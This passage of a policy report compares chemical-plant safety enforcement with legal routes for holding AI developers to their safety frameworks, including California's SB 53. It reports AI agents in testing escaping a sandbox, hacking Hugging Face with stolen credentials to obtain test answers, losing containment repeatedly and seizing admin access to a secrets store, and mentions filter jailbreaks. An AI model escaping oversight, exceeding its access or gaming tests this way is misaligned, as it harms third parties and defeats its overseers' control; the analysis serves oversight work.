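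Some of these defects were easy to prove from the documents. The start-up form had blanks, and the change review's dates showed that Williams had begun it after the plant restarted. But an inspector who opened the 2001 file years later would probably have been too late to cite Williams for the late review, because OSHA has a six-month deadline. Nobody could have known from the tracking system alone that "Complete" was wrong. An inspector who took the 2011 hazard analysis out to the exchangers would have found no seal on the idle one. From mid-2012 even a desk review could have caught the problem, because the hazard analysis showed seals on both exchangers and the diagram showed only one.

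The CSB described one wilful charge that OSHA brought against Williams, for having no written procedure for the work done that day. Williams had only a generic procedure from 1996, written for exchangers piped the other way round. The company contested the charge, and OSHA reduced it from wilful to serious.

After the accident, Williams linked closing a hazard analysis action to the paperwork for the change review and start-up review, so that a missing review would be noticed. It also began checking diagrams against the equipment before each new analysis. The Board regarded the compliance audits that PSM requires as tests of basic compliance, so it also asked for an independent expert to assess the quality of the plant's reviews at least every three years.

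### Tesoro Anacortes, 2010: safeguards that nobody had shown to work

On 2 April 2010 a heat exchanger ruptured at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington. The explosion and fire killed seven workers. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger* (2014) attributes the rupture to high temperature hydrogen attack, in which hydrogen enters hot steel, forms methane inside it and opens cracks. The American Petroleum Institute publishes charts, called Nelson curves, that are supposed to show the temperatures and pressures each type of steel can withstand.

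Tesoro's hazard analyses had considered this kind of damage and listed safeguards against it. The CSB found that the safeguards were weak and that the team's assumptions may have narrowed its analysis. In its responses to comments on a draft of the report, the CSB singled out the use of design temperatures, the ones the equipment was supposed to run at, which helped persuade Tesoro that the exchangers were not at risk. It said that measured temperatures would have shown staff that conditions in parts of two exchangers were more dangerous than the analysis assumed. According to a CSB announcement of a video on the accident, Tesoro's engineers and corrosion experts did not believe that the damage could occur in the exchanger that failed.

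According to Lincoln Daily News (2014), Tesoro disagreed with several findings in the draft and objected to how the Board described its safety culture.

An inspector could hardly have cited the plan's central defect in advance, because the team had considered the hazard and listed safeguards. To win a case, OSHA's counterpart in Washington would have had to show that the safeguards would not work, and the published standards were little help. The API practice set no minimum requirements for preventing hydrogen attack. The Board's modelling also put some of the damaged steel on the safe side of the Nelson curve, so even an inspector with accurate temperatures could have passed part of the exchanger. No rule required plants to install resistant steel, according to *Statement by CSB Chairman Rafael Moure-Eraso Commending Unanimous Board Approval*. Washington's inspectors did audit Tesoro under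 the state's version of OSHA's refinery programme.

The temperatures were the easiest part of the analysis to check. Without judging the metallurgy, an inspector could have asked where each figure came from and whether anyone had measured it. The answers would not have proved a violation, but they would have exposed the assumption behind Tesoro's conclusion. ISHN's *Safer technology needed* reports that, after the accident, the Board urged Tesoro in draft recommendations to validate the damage hazards and safeguards in its analyses. An AI developer could leave an outsider with similarly unsupported claims by listing "model refusals" and "misuse monitoring" as safeguards without test results for either.

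The Board also criticised the hazard analyses for how they treated unusual operations, and Tesoro for not controlling access to the exchangers during a hazardous start-up. An inspector could observe the lack of access control, but only by being there during the start-up.

### Chevron Richmond, 2012: expert advice that stayed outside the plan

On 6 August 2012 a pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and the escaping hydrocarbons caught fire. CSB's final report is *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015). Six employees suffered minor injuries, and about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment over the following weeks, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*. Sulfur compounds had thinned the pipe wall. This process, called sulfidation corrosion, is faster in carbon steel that contains little silicon.

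Chevron's specialists understood the danger. Between 2002 and 2011, staff made at least six recommendations to inspect the piping more thoroughly or replace it with better metal, according to ISHN's *Chevron could have prevented Richmond refinery accident*, an article on the Board's draft report. Management did not carry them out. The company's technical arm had also advised its refineries to inspect every component of piping at risk, but it had no formal process for making sure that they did (CSB, *Status Change Summary*, 2017).

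The hazard analyses did not make up for this. Chevron had the expertise but no formal method for including corrosion in the analyses, so a team would consider a type of damage only if one of its members happened to know about it, according to a second CSB *Status Change Summary* from 2017.

An inspector reading the plan would therefore have seen little sign of the advice. PSM's hazard analysis element requires a plant to resolve recommendations from its hazard analysis team, but not those in a corrosion engineer's memo. The mechanical integrity element requires a plant to inspect equipment more often if its operating experience shows the need, and an inspector who had the memos could have based a charge on that requirement. But the inspector would have had to know the memos existed, and Chevron could have replied that its engineers disagreed over how urgent the problem was.

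Published standards were of limited use here too. When it announced the final report, the CSB asked API to establish and strengthen minimum requirements for preventing sulfidation failures. It also asked Chevron to oversee more closely, at the corporate level, how refineries applied internal safety guidance.

Chevron later adopted formal reviews of the ways its equipment could corrode or crack, and used them in its hazard analyses. The Board accepted this in 2017. An inspector can request the reviews and compare the hazards they list with those in the analysis. The Board also wanted California to require plants to document how they had considered safer designs, including in hazard analyses and change reviews. CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2018) records that the Board accepted an alternative from the state.

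An AI company's plan could have the same gap. If security staff repeatedly urged stronger protection for model weights, but the company had promised only "appropriate" security in its published framework, ignoring the staff would not clearly breach the framework. An enforcer would need a law or a plan that required the company to answer such recommendations in writing.

### Whether the pattern has persisted

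The evidence from recent accidents is thin. In 2022 a release of naphtha, a flammable petroleum liquid, caused a fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. The Board's final report listed Texas City among several publicly investigated incidents relevant to the fire, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025). This suggests that lessons from 2005 were still relevant at a BP refinery 17 years later, but it does not show that anyone at Toledo recorded a requirement as met when it was not. Showing that would require comparing the plant's records with its conduct, as investigators did at Texas City and Geismar.

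### Which elements an outsider can check

The accident reports reveal problems that citation counts don't show. Start-up reviews drew only about 1% of recent citations, but BP skipped one before the Texas City explosion and Williams approved one with blanks. Inspectors probably cite them rarely because reviews take place in the days before a start-up, when few inspectors are on site. Operating procedures drew many citations, yet the Texas City procedure had an incorrect annual certificate.

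The table sorts the 14 PSM elements into three groups: auditable, auditable in form only, and boilerplate. For elements that are auditable in form only, an outsider can tell whether a document exists and when someone completed it, but not whether the work behind it was done, or done well. Boilerplate is text so general that no conduct would clearly breach it. Few elements are entirely boilerplate. More often, an otherwise checkable element contains a vague word, as when the Texas City start-up procedure called for "adequate" staffing without defining it.

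| Element | Group | Citation record | Accident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical integrity | Auditable | Among the most cited; test logs and thickness limits supply proof | No written test procedures for the instruments that failed at Texas City |
| Process safety information | Auditable | Heavily cited; inspectors can compare diagrams and pressure ratings with equipment | Williams's diagram lacked the new valves; Texas City lacked relief valve calculations |
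| Operating procedures | Auditable (doubtful) | Heavily cited; a missing procedure is easy to prove | Managers certified an outdated procedure at Texas City, and it took control-room data to show how far practice differed |
| Hot work permit | Auditable (doubtful) | Hardly cited, though a permit either exists or does not | Not a key issue in any of the four reports |
| Process hazard analysis | Form only (doubtful) | Heavily cited, often for overdue findings or a specific omission | Overfilling missed at Texas City; weak safeguards at Tesoro; an unchecked fix at Williams |
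| Management of change | Form only | Provable once an inspector knows of the change | Williams's review came late and missed the hazard; BP placed nine trailers without one |
| Pre-startup safety review | Form only | Rarely cited | Skipped at Texas City, partly blank at Williams |
| Incident investigation | Form only (doubtful) | Larger share in long inspections | Three of eight earlier releases at Texas City were in no database |
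| Compliance audits | Form only | Dates and reports are easy to check | BP's audits found serious faults that it did not fix |
| Training | Form only | Small share, although the rule requires records | BP cut its central training staff from 28 to eight and had no simulators for practising start-ups |
| Contractors | Form only (doubtful) | Small share; private audits found unverified skills | Contractors died at Texas City because of where BP put trailers, which this element does not cover |
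| Emergency planning | Form only (doubtful) | Small share | Emergency response was a key issue at Chevron |
| Employee participation | Boilerplate (doubtful) | A missing plan is easy to cite, a failure to consult is not | Fear of reporting at Texas City; reluctance to stop work at Chevron |
| Trade secrets | Boilerplate (doubtful) | Absent from the tallies | Not a key issue in any of the four reports |

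Hazard analysis is the hardest element to place because it belongs partly in both groups. The duty to resolve recommendations belongs in the first group, with the auditable elements. Inspectors can prove that a recommendation is overdue or that a team left out a pipe rack, which explains the element's share of citations. The quality of the analysis belongs in the second group, because at Texas City and Tesoro the analyses were finished and on file, and the fatal error was a judgement made in them.

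Employee participation is doubtful because the rule does not specify how much consultation is enough, though OSHA might have a case without any documents if many workers at a plant told inspectors that managers ignored them. Hot work and trade secrets are marked as doubtful because neither the citations nor the four accidents offer much evidence about them.

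## Choosing the legal duty that makes a plan binding

A company's departure from its own safety plan has legal consequences only if a law provides for them. In chemical plants, the PSM rule does so by requiring employers to follow many of the schedules and limits they wrote themselves. An AI developer's plan can become binding through a statute that orders the company to follow it, laws against misleading the public, a signed agreement with a government, or lawsuits by investors and injured people. The enforcer has to prove quite different things under each. California is the best place to compare them. It has a statute that orders companies to follow their plans and a 2025 agreement with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In November 2026 it also sued OpenAI under much older and more general laws.

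### A statutory duty to follow the plan

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12(a)). Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty for several violations, including when a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The official digest at the head of the act leaves out the words "comply with", but without them, a company that had published a plan and set up procedures to carry it out could argue that a single departure broke no law.

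The attorney general would have to prove that the company is a large frontier developer, which the leading companies could hardly dispute. The state would also have to show that the company's framework contained a commitment covering the model in question and that the company's conduct fell short of it. The act does not mention intent, and the state would not have to show that anyone was harmed, that the plan was inadequate, or that the departure from it was dangerous, although the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. The duty works much like PSM's requirement that a plant fix any pipe whose wall is thinner than the plant's own limit.

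By its terms, SB 53's good-faith exception does not cover a company's failure to follow its plan, such as skipping a test. The exception limits only "this subdivision", meaning subdivision (e), which bans false statements. It protects statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The duty to comply with the plan is in subdivision (a).

Suppose a framework promises that, before each new model is released, an outside team will test its ability to help make biological weapons. A manager wrongly believes the team has finished, so the company publishes a report saying so and releases the model. If the belief was sincere and reasonable, the company is not liable for the report, but it is still liable for releasing the model without the promised test. The honest mistake would not be a defence, though a judge might take it into account when setting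 the penalty.

The duty is only as firm as the wording of the framework it refers to. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as setting thresholds and securing model weights, so a company could argue that a description of an approach is not a promise. Readers already disagree about what some frameworks require. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model, and Fortune (2026) quoted the company as "confident in our compliance".

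The act also defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks. A company's ordinary security rules, or an internal policy on how to run experiments, may fall outside the duty even if staff treat them as mandatory. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Employees who handle serious safety incidents are protected from retaliation when they report a violation to the attorney general, so they can supply evidence.

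### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their own frameworks. The maximum penalty is the same as for breaking a framework, and again only the attorney general can sue.

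The state has to show that the company made a false or misleading statement and that the error was material (roughly, important enough to matter to a reasonable reader). The company is not liable if it meets both conditions of the good-faith exception. An executive who sincerely believed that the tests had taken place, but never asked to see a result, would meet the first condition and probably fail the second. The act does not specify which side has to prove good faith.

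This ban can apply to a company even if its plan is too vague to violate. If a developer promised only "appropriate" testing but reported five tests after running three, the report would be false whatever the plan required.

SB 53 limits how far a company can reduce its legal risk by publishing very little. The transparency report that a large developer publishes with each new frontier model must include the steps it took to fulfil its framework. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The attorney general can check both the reports and the summaries against the company's records, but outsiders can check only the reports, because the act exempts the summaries from California's public records law.

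The good-faith exception would matter most in a case like that of the Williams chemical plant, which marked a recommendation "Complete" after locking open only one of two valves. An AI developer that published a similar entry could argue that it made an honest mistake, and the case would depend on whether it was reasonable to trust the entry without checking. Under a duty to follow the plan, failing to complete the step would be enough to establish a violation.

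### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over a cyberattack that the company's models had carried out in July. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC.

#### The July intrusion

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models by running them as agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents ran in a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and disclosed that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes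 after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test. They reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the agents had also compromised parts of its research infrastructure. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

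#### What the state alleges

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that during experiments the company deliberately leaves out or removes protections that it builds into its public models. He also claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Yet it had assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

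The allegation that comes closest to describing a broken safety plan is that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Bonta does not name the policies in that passage. They could include the framework that SB 53 requires, or be internal rules the public has never seen.

Bonta presents the July attack as one of many. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that the other targets included the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. The state says that in one case agents gained administrator access to the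 OpenAI system that stores the company's passwords and keys. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. In August the company had already promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

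The remarks that the Associated Press quoted do not address the charge that OpenAI broke its own policies. If every lab has trouble containing its agents, that helps OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable, but it helps less against the charge that the company misdescribed those precautions to the public.

The case is at an early stage. No court ruling or formal answer from OpenAI had emerged by 23 November 2026, when The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* covered a newsletter in which Bonta repeated his accusations.

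#### What the state has to prove

Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provisions on its first page. The Unfair Competition Law forbids any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to show that anyone relied on the deception. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, so the state can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce a statute that has no remedy of its own. The Institute for Law & AI expects the state to enforce AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, this way.

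A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share. Under Bonta's theory, OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

Breaking an internal policy does not by itself violate either law, but it can help prove a violation. If OpenAI told the public that it constantly monitored its experiments while its staff ignored its monitoring rules, the breach would be strong evidence that the public statement was misleading. If the company had never publicly described its precautions, Bonta would have to argue that breaking the rules was unfair to the public or made the testing unreasonable. "Unfair" and "unreasonable" are broad terms, and a judge could rule either way.

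Public nuisance is the less predictable claim, because American courts disagree about how far it reaches. A California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against former makers of lead paint in 2017. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, ruling that the state had stretched the doctrine too far.

#### Why the state might not rely on SB 53

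Bonta does not cite SB 53 on the first page or in the opening paragraphs of the complaint, and the press reports mention only unfair competition and nuisance. The act had been in force for more than six months when the attack happened, so its start date did not prevent him from citing it. He could still use it, since a breach of SB 53 would be an unlawful business practice.

Bonta may have chosen the general laws over SB 53 because of the remedies they offer. SB 53 provides for a penalty but gives no power to order a developer to change how it works. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI stop the practices he objects to, which the general laws allow. They also allow him to seek restitution and the company's profits from the alleged violations.

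SB 53 is also hard to apply to these facts. A framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face attack caused far less harm than the act's definition describes. But the definition also covers foreseeable risks, and a framework must address risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Bonta could therefore argue that the framework should have governed these tests. To prove that OpenAI failed to comply with it, however, he would need to show that the tests broke a commitment in the framework. Breaking some other internal policy would not be enough.

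The duty to report incidents is narrower still. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under the act to report the 50 or more incidents it allegedly kept from the public.

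OpenAI has treated the testing stage as a gap in the law. On 22 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to cover the monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). An enforcer might reasonably hesitate to make the first major case under a new statute depend on whether the statute already covers such tests.

States without a law like SB 53 can also use the general route. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over harm that it attributes to ChatGPT. The suit makes ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (National Law Review, 2026). Such suits can reach almost any conduct, but the state has to establish what the company should have done, whereas under a duty to follow the plan, the company has already written that standard.

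### Negotiated undertakings

A government can sometimes get a company to sign its commitments. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to reorganising its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records what OpenAI agreed to in return. The nonprofit parent kept control of the new corporation.

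The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California. In its view, the most important is that the corporation's directors, when making safety and security decisions, may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. The commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) include a requirement that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, not serve on the corporation's board. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes. According to a second-hand account by AI CERTs, a certification company, the committee may halt the release of a model, and California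 can hire outside experts at OpenAI's expense.

To enforce an undertaking, the attorney general has to show that the company agreed to a term and broke it, but does not need to prove deception or harm. The company cannot easily deny that it made the commitment. How hard the breach is to prove depends on the term. Anyone can compare the membership of two boards or check the date on a notice. The rule that directors may consider only the mission is far harder to enforce, because it concerns what they were thinking. Minutes that mention the mission and never mention profit would satisfy the rule on paper whatever the directors' real reasons, much as a signed checklist satisfied BP's start-up procedure at Texas City.

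Critics doubted from the start that the agreement was strong enough. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that important questions about the safeguards remained unanswered, and OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how the Foundation would stay independent. The Foundation can appoint members of the corporation's board, but it holds only about 26% of the company's value.

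The larger weakness is that a state can bargain only when a company needs something from it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and needed the attorneys general to accept its restructuring. A developer that started as an ordinary business might never need their approval. The 2025 concessions that have attracted the most attention also concern who makes safety decisions, and a judge could not use them to determine how secure a sandbox has to be. Bonta signed the agreement nine months before the Hugging Face attack, yet on the first page of his suit he relies on general law.

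BP made a more specific commitment after the explosion at its Texas City refinery. It signed a settlement with OSHA that required it to correct hazards there, and in 2009 the agency charged it with failing to make corrections it had agreed to. By then, what BP had to fix was largely settled, so OSHA could check the refinery against the agreement.

### Claims by investors

Shareholders can sue a company that misled them about safety. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, they have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly misstated or misleadingly omitted a material fact, that they relied on the misstatement when they traded, and that it caused their loss. Courts reject claims based on "puffery", meaning praise or optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it.

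BP's investors tested where that line falls for safety statements. In 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused a vast oil spill. Shareholders sued over what BP had told them about its safety reforms after Texas City. In *In re BP p.l.c. Securities Litigation*, Keith Ellison, a federal judge in Houston, treated broad assurances about safety as too vague to support a claim. He let investors pursue claims over more concrete statements, such as those about BP's progress on particular reforms and the reach of its new operating management system. Investors alleged that the system did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon, which a court could check.

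Breaking a plan may not be enough to make a company liable to its investors. BP had promised, in a contract filed with securities regulators, to operate the Prudhoe Bay oil field in Alaska prudently. Investors sued after corroded pipelines there leaked. In *Reese v. BP Exploration (Alaska)* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaking such a promise does not make the promise a false statement. An investor in an AI company would therefore have a better claim if the company falsely said it had completed safety tests before release than if it broke a promise to complete them.

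Investors may struggle to recover damages even for a false statement of fact. In 2015 another federal appeals court refused to let the Deepwater Horizon investors bring their claims about BP's earlier safety statements as a single class action. The court reasoned that some of them might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. Investors with small holdings seldom find it worthwhile to sue alone.

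### Claims by injured people

A person injured by a company can sue for negligence, but has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this caused the injury. A safety plan helps with the second step because American courts generally allow a jury to treat a company's breach of its own safety rule as evidence of carelessness, though not as conclusive proof. The California Supreme Court took this approach in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision involving a police car responding to an emergency, when it held that the jury should have seen the police department's safety rules.

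An internal rule shows that the company foresaw the danger and thought the precaution was practical. The company can reply that it set itself a higher standard than reasonable care requires. Courts have a practical reason to allow that argument, because if every internal rule became a legal minimum, cautious companies would face more liability than careless ones, and their lawyers would advise them to write less down.

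Violating a statute carries more weight. California's Evidence Code presumes negligence if a defendant's violation of a statute injured someone the statute was meant to protect, in a way it was meant to prevent. Because SB 53 makes it a violation for a company to depart from its framework, an injured person could argue that the presumption applies. The attorney general's exclusive right to sue covers the act's civil penalty, and the act preserves rights and remedies under existing law. The question is still open, though, and a court could decide that the legislature meant to leave enforcement entirely to the attorney general.

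Tamlyn Hunt, a private plaintiff, sued OpenAI in Hawaii, arguing that ChatGPT was defective partly because the company had removed safety measures it once considered essential (*Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Scientific American). His other claims included negligent design, failure to warn and public nuisance. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, and Hunt was still opposing that request in August 2025, according to MLex's *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI* (2025).

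Negligence law generally provides little remedy until someone is hurt. If a developer skipped a promised test for biological weapons risk and released the model without incident, there would be no injured person to sue it, although SB 53 would let the attorney general sue over the skipped test.

### The routes compared

An enforcer may combine several of these claims. SB 53's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so the attorney general could sue over a single skipped test as a breach of the framework, a false report and an unlawful business practice.

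| Route | Who may sue | What they must show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow the plan (SB 53) | Attorney general only | The framework contained a commitment and the company did not keep it | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Ban on misleading statements (SB 53) | Attorney general only | The company made a materially false or misleading statement, outside the good-faith exception | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
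| Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general, some local prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Court orders and restitution; penalties of up to $2,500 per violation in government suits |
| Public nuisance | Chiefly public officials | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right | An order to end the nuisance |
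| Negotiated undertaking | The government that signed it | The company broke a term | Depends on the agreement and on the government's other powers over the company |
| Securities fraud | Investors, and federal regulators under somewhat different rules | A false statement of material fact, made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show reliance and loss | Damages for investors; penalties and court orders for regulators |
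| Negligence | Injured people | A lack of reasonable care that caused the injury, with breach of the plan as evidence | Damages |

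## Writing commitments that an outsider can test

When a company has a duty to follow its own plan, a charge can be no more exact than the sentence the company wrote. To prove a breach, an official has to work out from that sentence who had to act, what event triggered the duty, what they had to do and by when, what record would show it, and who decides if the facts or the wording are in doubt. Most AI frameworks name an action but leave several of the other details unspecified. The two disputes that arose over OpenAI's plans in 2026 were mainly about the trigger.

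### The rule on hazard analysis findings

Paragraph (e)(5) of the PSM rule applies when a team of experts has finished a study and given management a list of problems, a situation AI developers also face. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the employer to resolve each recommendation, document the resolution, write down the actions it will take, schedule and complete them, and tell affected workers about them.

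The trigger is the strongest part, because an inspector can check whether a recommendation is in the team's report and ask what management did about it without first judging how dangerous the plant is. The requirements to act "promptly", in "a timely manner" and "as soon as possible" are open to argument, but the employer must also write a schedule, and a missed date is easy to prove. The vague terms are still useful because they give OSHA grounds to object when a company schedules an urgent repair for five years later.

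The rule is weaker on proof that the work was done. Employers must keep the documented resolutions for the life of the process, but (e)(5) does not specify what the record of a completed action must contain. Williams could therefore mark a recommendation at Geismar "Complete" when only one of two exchangers had the fix. PSM's rule on equipment tests also requires the record to describe what the tester did and give the result. An AI company could likewise close each safety finding with an entry that names the person who checked the fix and describes what that person saw.

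Because each written recommendation creates a legal duty under rules like (e)(5), a team that wants to spare its managers trouble has a reason to write fewer recommendations or to begin them with "Consider".

An AI developer's test results could go through the same steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes how outside testers attacked a filter meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. They found six "universal jailbreaks", tricks that got forbidden material past the filter on every test prompt, and 14 that worked on most of them. They also found 132 cases in which the filter failed to step in when it should have. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the jailbreaks and promised to fix them, but the card gives no dates. The company's internal safeguards report may contain a schedule. Under a rule like (e)(5), OpenAI could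 still have released the model, but each jailbreak would have needed an entry with a decision, a date and eventually a record of the fix, and an official could have asked to see the list a year later.

### "Appropriate" safeguards

OpenAI has two plans. Since May 2026, it has designated one of them, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under SB 53. The framework's main promise on safeguards is that OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations". OpenAI also promises, more specifically, not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce that risk. The table compares this second promise with the chemical rule.

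| Part of the commitment | PSM paragraph (e)(5) | OpenAI's clause on remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The employer | OpenAI |
| Trigger | A recommendation from the hazard analysis team | Remaining risk above "acceptable" levels |
| Action | Resolve, document, schedule, complete, tell the workers affected | Add measures that "sufficiently minimize risk", or do not deploy |
| Deadline | The date in the employer's own schedule, and "as soon as possible" | Before deployment |
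| Record | Documented resolution, kept for the life of the process | A written justification for accepting the risk |
| Who decides in doubt | The employer at first, then OSHA and the Review Commission | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group |

OpenAI's clause sets a deadline and requires a written justification, and an official could easily prove that the justification was missing. But the duty depends on OpenAI's own judgment. The company decides whether a model has reached a higher risk tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it concludes that the risk is acceptable, the duty never arises. An official who disagreed would need experts to testify against the company's, as would an OSHA inspector who thought a hazard analysis was poor.

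Some sentences in the framework sound concrete but describe a design without promising a result. For example, OpenAI's list of security measures says "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress is outgoing network traffic). That could have been true even when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, since a sandbox existed and its default settings restricted traffic. If OpenAI had instead promised that no model under test can reach an address outside a listed set, and that the security team tries to break this barrier every week, the promise would have been false, and someone could have confirmed that from the logs.

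The precise commitments in OpenAI's framework mostly concern paperwork. The company will publish a change log within 30 days of a material update, decide every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and reassess the framework at least every 12 months. An official could check all three by looking at dates, but this would not show whether a model was safe to run.

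Other companies' plans have the same weakness. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, and left unclear who had the final decision. They also tended to promise future safeguards without specifying them.

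The overall grades are a poor measure of vagueness, because a framework also loses marks for leaving out a subject. They also depend on the graders' judgement and on a benchmark from industries with decades of practice. The finding about discretionary phrases is more useful to an enforcer. The study also suggests that companies could write better plans now, because a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, three times the median.

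An American regulator has already lost in court because its order was too vague. An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed file-sharing software that exposed the personal information of about 9,300 people. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered LabMD to run a data security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out the order as unenforceable.

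The court reached that result by imagining how the FTC would enforce the order. The agency would go to a judge and accuse LabMD of contempt for leaving out some security measure. Experts for the two sides would disagree about whether a reasonable programme must include it. The order did not mention the measure, so the judge could not find clear proof that LabMD had disobeyed. If the judge added the measure to the order, the FTC could return the next month with another measure, and the court would end up managing LabMD's computer security. The FTC responded by writing more specific orders that required measures such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption.

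*LabMD* concerned an order enforceable through contempt, which requires more exact wording than an ordinary lawsuit. The court assumed for the sake of argument that careless data security could break the law. A vague framework therefore does not make SB 53 invalid, and California's courts do not have to follow the decision. The decision is more relevant to the court order that Attorney General Bonta wants against OpenAI. If a judge ordered the company only to test its models "safely", the next dispute would require competing experts again.

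### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its accusation depended on one row of a table in OpenAI's older and more detailed plan, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under that plan, OpenAI rates models as High or Critical in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

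For that rating, a column of "safeguard guidelines" lists what OpenAI will require, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place.

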